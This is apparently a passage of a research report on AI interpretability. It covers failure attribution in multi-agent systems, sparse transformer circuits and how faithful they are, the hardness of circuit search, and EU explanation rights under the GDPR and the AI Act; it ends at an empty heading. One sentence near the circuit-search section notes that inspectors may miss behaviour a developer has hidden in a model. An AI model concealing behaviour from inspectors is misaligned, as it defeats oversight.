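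OpenAI had looked into similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault and blamed a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced it with a summary, and repeated summaries made the model less accurate. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team also found two stray line breaks in the text sent to the model and concluded that they made no difference.

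To narrow the search, the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of code on or off, and planned to remove 80 more. This was a sensible alternative to testing the combinations, since 140 switches have more than $10^{42}$ possible settings and form 9,730 pairs.

Investigators can also report "a combination of small things" when they have missed a cause. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes a security change, released on October 1, 2025, that altered the settings passed to programs Codex launched. Those programs then fell back to other behaviour without any obvious error message, but only in the public version and on certain users' machines. The fault persisted after OpenAI's investigation, and Fitch identified it in January 2026. It doesn't refute the team's conclusion, since it depended on the user's set-up, but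 it shows how hard it is to rule out one more cause.

Users can't tell from the symptoms whether to blame the model or the software around it. Ben Sghaier's group found that they habitually blame the model. The model is sometimes at fault. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments in April 2026, and how OpenAI traced this to faults in reinforcement learning that had affected its models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

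### Can a team's failure be traced to one agent and one step?

Some systems divide a task among several agents, often copies of one model with different instructions and tools. One might plan the work, another search the web, and a third check the result. When the system fails, its developer wants to know which agent to fix. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that later ones have followed, tests whether software can identify that agent. It contains records of 184 failures, and for each one, human experts marked one agent and one step as responsible.

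Even when current models can read such a record, they usually pick the wrong step. *DeFA* (2026) reports that when GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max went through the records step by step, they found the right step in 22–27% of cases and the right agent in 41–47%. They came within three steps of the right one about 60% of the time. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. *AgenTracer* describes a specially trained eight-billion-parameter model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18%.

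Failures are hard to attribute partly because the records show what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from such records. They collected 220 new failures from three systems with complete logs, and kept the systems runnable so that an attribution method could rerun them from any step. The table gives average scores for a method that could search the log and was given the correct answer to the task.

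| What the method could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| Complete log and reruns | 67% | 33% |

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. Still, complete logs improved the results a lot, while reruns helped surprisingly little. Early mistakes were especially hard to find, perhaps because a bad plan can take a long time to cause visible damage. In one system, Magentic-One, the method located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third.

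A harder problem is that the "right" step depends on a definition. Imagine that a research agent reports a wrong date at step 2, and a checking agent approves it at step 4. Who&When's label goes to the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, which suggests the researcher. Chen and colleagues instead choose the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

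The team could still have recovered until the checker missed the mistake, so on this definition the checker is responsible. Both answers are reasonable, because correcting either error would have prevented the failure. In another run, two agents might each make a mistake that is fatal by itself. Anyone looking for a single step whose correction would have saved the task would then find none.

*Who&When Pro*, a larger successor with 12,326 failures, avoids the ambiguity by creating the failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there, and lets the run continue. It keeps the result only if the team now fails, according to *ReCast* (2026). Each failure therefore has a known cause, but this method also selects for failures with one cause, and real teams may fail in messier ways.

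Injected errors can also leave traces in the log. In one part of the benchmark, the log contains no reasoning after the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that picking the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time, and that models trained on the benchmark learned this shortcut. A high score there is weak evidence that a model can diagnose failures that were not injected.

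Experts often disagree about which steps caused a natural failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step that helped cause each of 289 failures. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. Sometimes the experts disagreed about how the team of agents should have approached the task. One expected it to search the web first, while another thought that writing code was equally acceptable. The paper concludes that models' low scores on earlier benchmarks come mainly from the assumption that each failure has one correct answer.

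Assuming that a single step caused a failure is probably fair for short, rule-bound tasks but not for open-ended research. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label the critical step in each of 486 failures. They agreed closely on customer-service tasks, with a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less on coding tasks, which averaged about 120 steps and had a kappa of 0.67. The two studies asked different questions, and people who may mark as many steps as they like will disagree about the minor ones even if they would agree on the most important. Customer-service tasks also tend to have clearer rules about what an agent should do.

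### What logs and replays can settle

Developers can use a complete log of inputs and outputs to see what each component received and produced, which is enough to resolve many disputes. If they find that the search tool returned an outdated page, they needn't wonder whether the model invented the rule. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI's engineers improved their logging until they could trace a reported conversation to the specific hardware that had processed it.

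A log can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so the developer needs a replay. In some settings a replay gives an exact answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses customer-service tasks that count as successful if the database ends up in the right state. The decisive step is the first change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce that state. A program can check this without running a model. Some failures have no such step, because the agent did nothing harmful but failed to do what it should have done. In those cases the benchmark, by convention, marks the point where the agent gave up.

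Most replays have to run the model again, so their results vary by chance. If the team succeeds in two out of ten reruns when nobody changes anything, one success after a correction is very weak evidence that the correction helped. It is even harder to show that failure was inevitable. If a team has a 5% chance of recovering after a certain mistake, twenty reruns would all fail about 36% of the time, and the developer would wrongly conclude that recovery was impossible. Fixing the temperature and the order in which numbers are added removes this noise, but the replay then shows only one of the paths that the team might have taken.

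*RecordRoute* (2026) notes that some newer methods allow for the uncertainty by returning a range of suspect steps instead of one. That may be enough for a developer looking for something to repair, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to trace a harmful decision to whoever was responsible. Replays can show that either a better search or a better check alone would have prevented the wrong date, but they can't show how to divide the blame between the two agents. That depends on whose job it was to catch the error, which the developer has to decide when assigning the agents their roles.

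## Could smaller models or better methods remove the opacity?

Making AI models smaller should make them easier to explain if they are opaque because they have so many parts. But if the opacity comes from how the parts combine, a large model with few connections might be easier to explain than a smaller one in which everything affects everything else. The philosopher Anders Søgaard has made a careful case that the cause is size.

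### Søgaard's test

Søgaard takes a model that people generally consider transparent, adds one property of neural networks, and asks whether the result is opaque. If it is, that property is sufficient for opacity. Removing a property from a neural network would be a worse test, because the network could stay opaque for other reasons even if the removed property had contributed to its opacity.

The transparent models are small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier can score a film review by adding up one number per word:

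$$\ln\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{positive})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{negative})}$$

A word that appears in 2% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whatever the other words are.

| Property added | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | Naive Bayes with millions of weights |
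| Continuous values | No | No | Small naive Bayes |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Small decision tree |
| Internal variables with no direct meaning | No | No | A tree that tests mass, computed from volume and density |
| Training in steps whose order matters | No | Yes | A neural network with two parameters |

Søgaard examines the effect of size by imagining reviews of increasing length. "These four positive words outweigh these two negative ones" is a decent explanation of how a short review was classified. The same sort of explanation for a very long review would list more words than anyone can keep in mind. But a large naive Bayes classifier doesn't have training opacity, because each of its numbers comes from counts that anyone can check against the training data.

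Søgaard argues that nonlinearity does not in itself make a model opaque, using the example of a decision tree that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. The tree is nonlinear but easy to follow.

Training in steps makes the training opaque only when the order of the steps matters. One tree-building algorithm, ID5R, learns from examples one at a time but always ends up with the same tree whatever their order, so Søgaard doesn't count it as opaque. A two-parameter network does count, because thousands of examples may have changed each weight and developers often don't record the order. The training history doesn't affect inference opacity. A network that happened to start with exactly the same weights, and so needed no training, would be just as easy or hard to explain.

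One could object that neural networks are opaque because they have all these properties at once. Søgaard replies that some networks lack one or more of them, such as those without nonlinear steps. Online random forests, collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of examples, can be large, use internal variables and train in steps, yet researchers often consider them transparent. This example also raises a problem for Søgaard, since a large transparent forest would mean that size isn't sufficient for opacity either. Søgaard reports finding no small model with inference opacity, and proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none.

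### Many parts, or parts that combine?

The tree for coloured shapes supports Søgaard more strongly than it might seem to. If "red" and "cylinder" are the two factors, their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, the largest possible for an output between 0 and 1. Neither colour nor shape alone helps predict the answer. So a small enough model can be transparent even when its output depends entirely on the interaction between factors.

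But adding one property at a time to a small model can't show what interactions do in a large one. Comparing large models whose parts' effects add together with large models whose parts interact helps show this.

Nobody can hold all of a naive Bayes classifier's million weights in mind, so Søgaard is right that such a classifier is opaque in one sense, but a person can still get a short, true answer to most questions about it. To find out whether a review would still count as positive without the word "dull", an analyst can look up one weight and subtract it from the review's score. They can also add up the weights of all the words about acting, and that subtotal will be correct whatever the review says about the plot. For a language model, the analyst would have to run the model again without "dull", and the result might not hold for any other review.

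A neural network with a hundred layers of 1,000 neurons has 100 million weights. If each layer only multiplies and adds, an analyst can multiply the layers together to get a single table of a million numbers, each measuring how much one input contributes to one output. A nonlinear rule between the layers makes this impossible. Nonlinearity therefore makes a large network much harder to understand, although it causes no such difficulty in a small tree.

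Even where parts do combine, size can be less of a problem than it looks. A balanced decision tree with a million possible outcomes needs only about 20 yes-or-no questions to reach any one of them, so anyone could explain a particular decision even though nobody could summarise the whole tree.

Søgaard attributes the opacity of training to the order of the examples, which is a form of interaction, since order matters only when the effect of one example depends on the examples before it. Søgaard estimates that an account of training with $m$ batches of data and $n$ parameters has to summarise at least $m \times n^2$ interactions. With a million of each, that is $10^{18}$, a million times the number of individual weight updates.

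Søgaard's hypothesis about small models is harder to dispute. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the network with six hidden neurons for which Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 explanations. Anyone can trace how it gets from its two inputs to its output, so it is transparent by Søgaard's definition, although tracing these steps doesn't reveal which algorithm it uses.

### Training a model with few connections

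Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI came close to testing the two accounts on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each update, the training software kept only the largest weights in each matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could directly affect only a few others.

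The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Disabling a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on that task.

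The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head copies the type to the position where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Their explanation is much more convincing because it correctly predicted a new mistake.

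Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave them more neurons, with fewer connections per neuron. The wider models had smaller circuits and predicted code better. This is the most useful result for the dispute over size, because the wider models should have been harder to explain if the number of neurons were the problem.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to use. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second that way, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose cores, which handle scattered nonzero weights better. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with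 more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Both problems remain, according to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A sparse model might still help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translated the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These are early results on two easy tasks in a four-layer model.

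### Are the small circuits faithful?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting question marks, only some of the sparse models did.

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, for which the model shouldn't have a circuit. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about ten nodes. Evidently, the search can construct a circuit that the model doesn't use, as well as find one that it does.

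In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. In the prompts that Drori used for the search, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by giving the opposite of the second person's pronoun. Many of the circuits seem to have done this. When both people had the same gender, these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, but the full model was right 81% of the time.

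Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao set them to their average values, and this difference may matter. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that it also made them less faithful. With average values, matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. A 16-fold reduction in circuit size is therefore only as meaningful as the evidence that the circuits are real, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't pass the strictest tests.

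In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*", and they tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao's model and 10% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in a small Pythia model.

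That difference is large, but most of the weights in even the best model remain unexplained. Some may have explanations the method couldn't express, because its rules could refer only to particular words and their neighbours. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### More neurons, fewer at a time

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories. In the main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal for each token. Another language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and then used it to guess which new passages would activate that neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

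| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense model that predicts text equally well | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense model of equal width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The last two models have the same number of neurons, so size can't explain the gap between them. If anything, the wider dense models had more readable neurons than the narrow one, though the differences were small. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones. Fitting the same behaviour into fewer neurons, which is how superposition arises, made the model harder to read.

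Across the models they trained, the researchers could reduce the number of active neurons from 64 to eight without predicting text any worse, and they had to make the layers only about 2.3 times as wide to do so. This may not hold for text very different from children's stories.

Removing connections from a finished model seems to help much less. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted 70% or 90% of the weights in a model that recognises objects in photographs, then retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. Zhang then extracted the circuits used to recognise 100 kinds of object. Compared with the original model's circuits, they had about a third as many weights after the 70% deletion and a ninth as many after the 90% deletion, but slightly more nodes on average. In the original model, the average circuit for one kind of object contained about 11,000 nodes, or 15% of the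 model's total.

The pruned models had fewer parameters and fewer connections but were no simpler, which is a problem for both accounts. One likely reason is that Gao's models had to learn their tasks with few connections, whereas Zhang's had already spread each task over thousands of nodes before pruning. Zhang also kept at least one weight in ten, a hundred times the share in Gao's sparsest models. The comparison also depends on how simplicity is measured. Gao and colleagues counted connections, and by that measure Zhang's circuits would also look much simpler.

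### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, developers should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. She thinks it is a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. In one of the best-known examples, a list of roughly three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

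Another option is a generalised additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a doctor can see how the estimated risk changes with age. The curve also avoids the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, because it shows the whole relationship instead of reducing it to one score. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes a limited number of pairs of inputs, each of which a person can inspect as a small chart. On hospital data about pneumonia, it was about as accurate as methods that are much harder to read.

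The model also made the dangerous error of rating patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia, probably because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Because the effect of asthma was a separate term, doctors could find and remove it. In a dense neural network, the same error might be spread over many weights that also have other functions.

These models do well on tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or blood pressure. They do much worse on images and ordinary language, where a single pixel or word means little without the others. A bank that scores loan applications therefore has an alternative to an opaque model, and should have to show that the opaque one is noticeably more accurate before using it. The developer of a chat assistant has no such alternative. The sparse language models come closest, and so far they can handle short pieces of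 code and children's stories.

### Short or faithful

If a developer can't replace a large model, they can try to summarise it. Søgaard compares this to summarising a long novel, where a shorter summary has to leave out more. If $f$ is the model and $g$ is a simpler stand-in that a person can understand, the aim is to find

$$\min_g \; D(f,g) + \lambda\,|g|$$

where $D$ measures how far the stand-in's answers differ from the model's, $|g|$ is the stand-in's size, and $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about brevity. Existing ways of shrinking models don't go nearly far enough for this purpose. Some methods can remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of accuracy, but this would still leave 50,000 out of a million.

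How much a summary must leave out depends on the interactions in the model. For a naive Bayes classifier, the ten largest weights are a fair summary, and they leave out only the sum of the other weights. For the tree with the red cylinders and blue boxes, even the best additive summary is useless, because it predicts 0.5 for everything.

Some functions have no short, exact explanation, which can be shown by counting. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, contains 24,000 bits, so there are at most $2^{24000}$ different pages. Twenty yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, and a function can output yes or no for each, so there are $2^{1048576}$ possible functions. Since a page can exactly explain only one function, nearly all of them have no exact one-page explanation, and no future method can change that. By contrast, an additive function of the same 20 inputs needs only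 21 numbers, which fit on a few lines.

This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, unlike Stein and Raidl's suspicion that some of the opacity of training is irreducible. But it applies to functions in general, almost all of which are random noise. Developers train models on data full of regularities, so a trained model may well be one of the rare functions with a reasonably short description. The circuits for quotation marks and brackets are encouraging, but Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

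### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Suppose a safety filter has to flag six kinds of request, and flags a request whenever at least one of three neurons responds. Neuron A responds to kinds 1, 2 and 3, neuron B to kinds 4, 5 and 6, and neuron C to kinds 1, 2, 4 and 5. The smallest circuit that flags all six kinds is A and B. An analyst who starts with the neuron that responds to the most kinds will pick C, then need A to cover kind 3 and B to cover kind 6, and so end up with all three neurons.

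The analyst can try every combination of three neurons, but not of thousands. Finding the smallest circuit is then a set cover problem, and nobody knows a method that always solves it in a reasonable time. The search is difficult because several neurons can deal with the same request. If every neuron dealt with different requests, the circuit would need them all.

In 2025 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many versions of the search for circuits in simple neural networks. They found that many versions are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is enough, though some more modest questions are easier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding circuits with provable guarantees, cites their analysis.

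Results like these rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. The basic one is P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026.

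Any claim about circuits that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis now needs another basis. But the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), so hardness results that assume only P ≠ NP still stand. Proofs that a search stays hard even when the circuit is small usually also assume that FPT ≠ W[1]. Nobody has disproved that assumption, but there is now one less reason to believe it, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied it.

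The refutation also makes no practical difference yet. According to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every combination only when a puzzle has more than $10^{10000}$ variables.

A proof that a search is intractable shows that no fast method can work on every network, but one might still work on trained networks. Analysts also rarely need the smallest circuit. In the set cover problem with 1,000 kinds of request, repeatedly picking the neuron that covers the most remaining requests always gives a circuit at most about 7.5 times the smallest possible size, and usually one much closer to it. Circuits whose parts interact in more complicated ways may not have any such guarantee. Developers can also train models to make the search easier, as Gao and colleagues did.

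Worst cases are a more serious concern when someone has a reason to create one. Even with full access to a model, inspectors may miss behaviour that its developer has hidden.

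## What explanations does the law require, and can they be given?

A bank in the European Union that refuses someone a loan through an automated decision has to explain the decision to them, even if its model is very complicated. The law rarely requires an explanation of a model's parameters, so this duty is easier to meet than it sounds. What a company has to explain depends on who is asking and why they need the explanation.

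### Four purposes of a legal explanation

| Purpose | Who needs it | What they need to find out | What this takes technically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | The person refused a loan | Which of their data the system used, and what would have changed the result | The exact inputs, and a working copy of the system as it was that day |
| Operate the system | The loan officer | What a score means, and when it is likely to be wrong | Error rates from tests, including tests on particular groups of people |
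| Check compliance | A public authority | Whether the system meets the legal requirements | Design documents, test results, logs, and access for the authority's own tests |
| Prove fault | A court | Whether a defect or a breach of duty caused harm | A comparison of what happened with what would have happened otherwise |

An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. A technical file of several hundred pages can help an authority, but an applicant would learn almost nothing from it.

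Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explaining a model's internal calculations from explaining why it produced a particular output. Naming one critical input can often explain an output, even if nobody knows every relationship inside the model. That may be enough for an applicant or a loan officer. The internal calculations matter more to an authority checking whether good test results will hold for untested cases, and to a claimant who has to show that a defect caused a one-time accident.

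### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on explanations for individuals is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that, according to the Vienna court that later heard the case, showed very good credit. The company argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more.

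The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

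The EU court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The company has this duty even when the calculation is complex. The court suggested that in a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

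A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access where it would put trade secrets at risk, and the ruling found that law incompatible with the GDPR.

The requirements to be concise and to describe what the system "actually applied" can conflict. A company that gives each factor a fixed number of points can meet both. A short description of a large neural network's procedure is likely to leave out interactions that affected the result. The court's suggestion about different data avoids much of this problem because it concerns the system's outputs, which a company can test without understanding the parameters. But the court left the Vienna judges to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK, so its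 value for more complicated models is still uncertain.

The right is also limited to decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU court had already widened that category in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treats a credit score itself as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A later proposal to amend the GDPR would have weakened the rules on automated decisions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among EU governments dropped that change.

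### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, concerns what providers of high-risk systems tell deployers. A system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce it, and foreseeable risks. "When appropriate", they must also cover its performance for particular groups. They must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such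 ability could therefore argue that it has nothing to describe, but would still have to make the output interpretable.

*Article 86* of the AI Act, also in the European Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation if they believe that a decision based on a high-risk system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers some cases that the GDPR right does not. It doesn't cover critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides the right.

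The European Commission's *Annex IV* covers technical documentation for the authorities. The provider must describe the system's general logic and main design choices, what the system optimises for, how its software components "build on or feed into each other", where the training data came from, and how the provider tested the system. Developers have or could record most of this information, even for a language model.

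Annex IV's requirement that the documentation cover "the relevance of the different parameters" is harder to satisfy. If that meant every weight in a neural network, no developer of a large model could comply, so it presumably refers to the main factors or settings. The annex also requires a description of the training data, but not an account of which examples produced which behaviour, so a provider can complete the documentation without knowing this.

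A provider takes a bigger risk if it volunteers a statement about which internal parts produce a behaviour, since most pairs of analyses in Mahale's test of such statements disagreed. The law doesn't clearly require that much detail, so a provider that can't support such a statement would do better to leave it out.

### When the duties start

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation leaves the wording of Article 13, Article 86 and Annex IV unchanged but postpones many of the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

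| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Article 13 and technical documentation, for uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| The Act's duties for high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use | August 2, 2030 |
| Article 86 | August 2, 2026 or December 2, 2027, depending on the reading |

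The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. Companies were about to face requirements such as being "sufficiently transparent" without standards that gave them technical ways to comply.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect, because the amendment postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk but not the chapter that contains Article 86. That chapter has applied since August 2, 2026, under the general rule in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But a company could argue that nobody can use a right about high-risk systems until the definition of "high-risk" applies. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules whose enforcement began in August 2026, and Article 86 isn't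 among them. An applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The Act does not cover private companies' high-risk systems that were already on the market at the start date unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model without ever having to meet the new duties, although the GDPR would still apply.

The amendment also extends the option of filing simplified documentation to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of no more than €150 million.

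At the same time, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. This mainly affects very large online platforms and companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as the makers of chat assistants often do. If a company fails to give correct and complete explanations during an inspection, the office can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

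An inspector can reasonably expect a complete explanation of why a router sent a request to a smaller model, but there may be no complete explanation of why the model gave the answer it did. The amendment doesn't address this difference, so the AI Office and the courts will have to decide when "we don't know" is a correct answer.

### One refused loan

Suppose someone applies online for a €5,000 bank loan. A scoring model from an outside supplier estimates an 8% chance that the applicant will default, and the bank's software automatically refuses anyone above 5%.

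The applicant asks for an explanation under the GDPR. The bank lists the data it used: the applicant's income, debts and years at their current address. It then reruns the model with different values.

| Change to the application | Estimated chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Refused |
| Income €300 a month higher | 7% | Refused |
| Debts €2,000 lower | 7% | Refused |
| Both of these changes | 4% | Approved |
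| Three more years at the same address | 4% | Approved |

If the bank tested only one change at a time, it could truthfully write that neither the higher income nor the lower debts would have led to approval. The applicant might conclude that working on either was pointless, although both changes together would have been enough. Adding up their separate effects wouldn't reveal this, because it would give a prediction of 6%, which is still a refusal.

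The bank can avoid this mistake by testing combinations. With 20 inputs and ten alternative values for each, testing every pair would take 19,000 runs, which requires little computing time for most scoring models. Testing every larger combination would soon become impractical, but the bank only has to find some realistic changes that would have led to approval.

There may be several such explanations, as there were several circuits for the same behaviour in GPT-2. This is less of a problem here because each explanation concerns the output, and anyone with access to the system can check it by rerunning the model. But the bank still chooses which explanation to send, and it might mention income and debts to avoid defending its use of addresses. The letter also doesn't show why the model gives so much weight to an address, or guarantee that next year's model will do the same.

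Nevertheless, the applicant now has something to contest. They can check whether the bank has the right address history, argue that a recent move is weak evidence about their finances, and ask for a human to reconsider. For these purposes, a correct list of inputs and a few reliable reruns of the model are probably more useful than a map of its neurons.

If a loan officer instead reads the score and makes the final decision, the GDPR right might not apply unless the officer relies heavily on the score. Consumer credit has its own rules for this situation. *Consumer Credit Directive 2.0* (Huertas, 2024) reports that the new EU directive on consumer loans applies in full from November 20, 2026. The directive gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. That right includes a clear explanation of the assessment, its logic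 and its risks.

Article 86 would add little for this applicant because other EU laws already entitle them to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article in general adds little to the GDPR right. Article 86 may matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejects partly because of an AI ranking, since no directive like the one on consumer credit covers that decision.

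Once the other duties apply, the supplier in the same loan example would have to tell the bank, under Article 13, about known circumstances that make the score less accurate, which might include a short credit history. The loan officer could then check those cases more carefully. Under Annex IV, an authority could see how the supplier tested the model for discrimination.

Some banks might use a language model to read applicants' bank statements and letters, which would make the explanation much less dependable. A small change in wording could alter the estimate, and the same application might get different results on different runs. The bank would have to run each version of the application many times and report how often it led to approval. It would also have to keep the exact version of the model, the system prompt and any documents that a search tool supplied.

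### Compensation without an explanation

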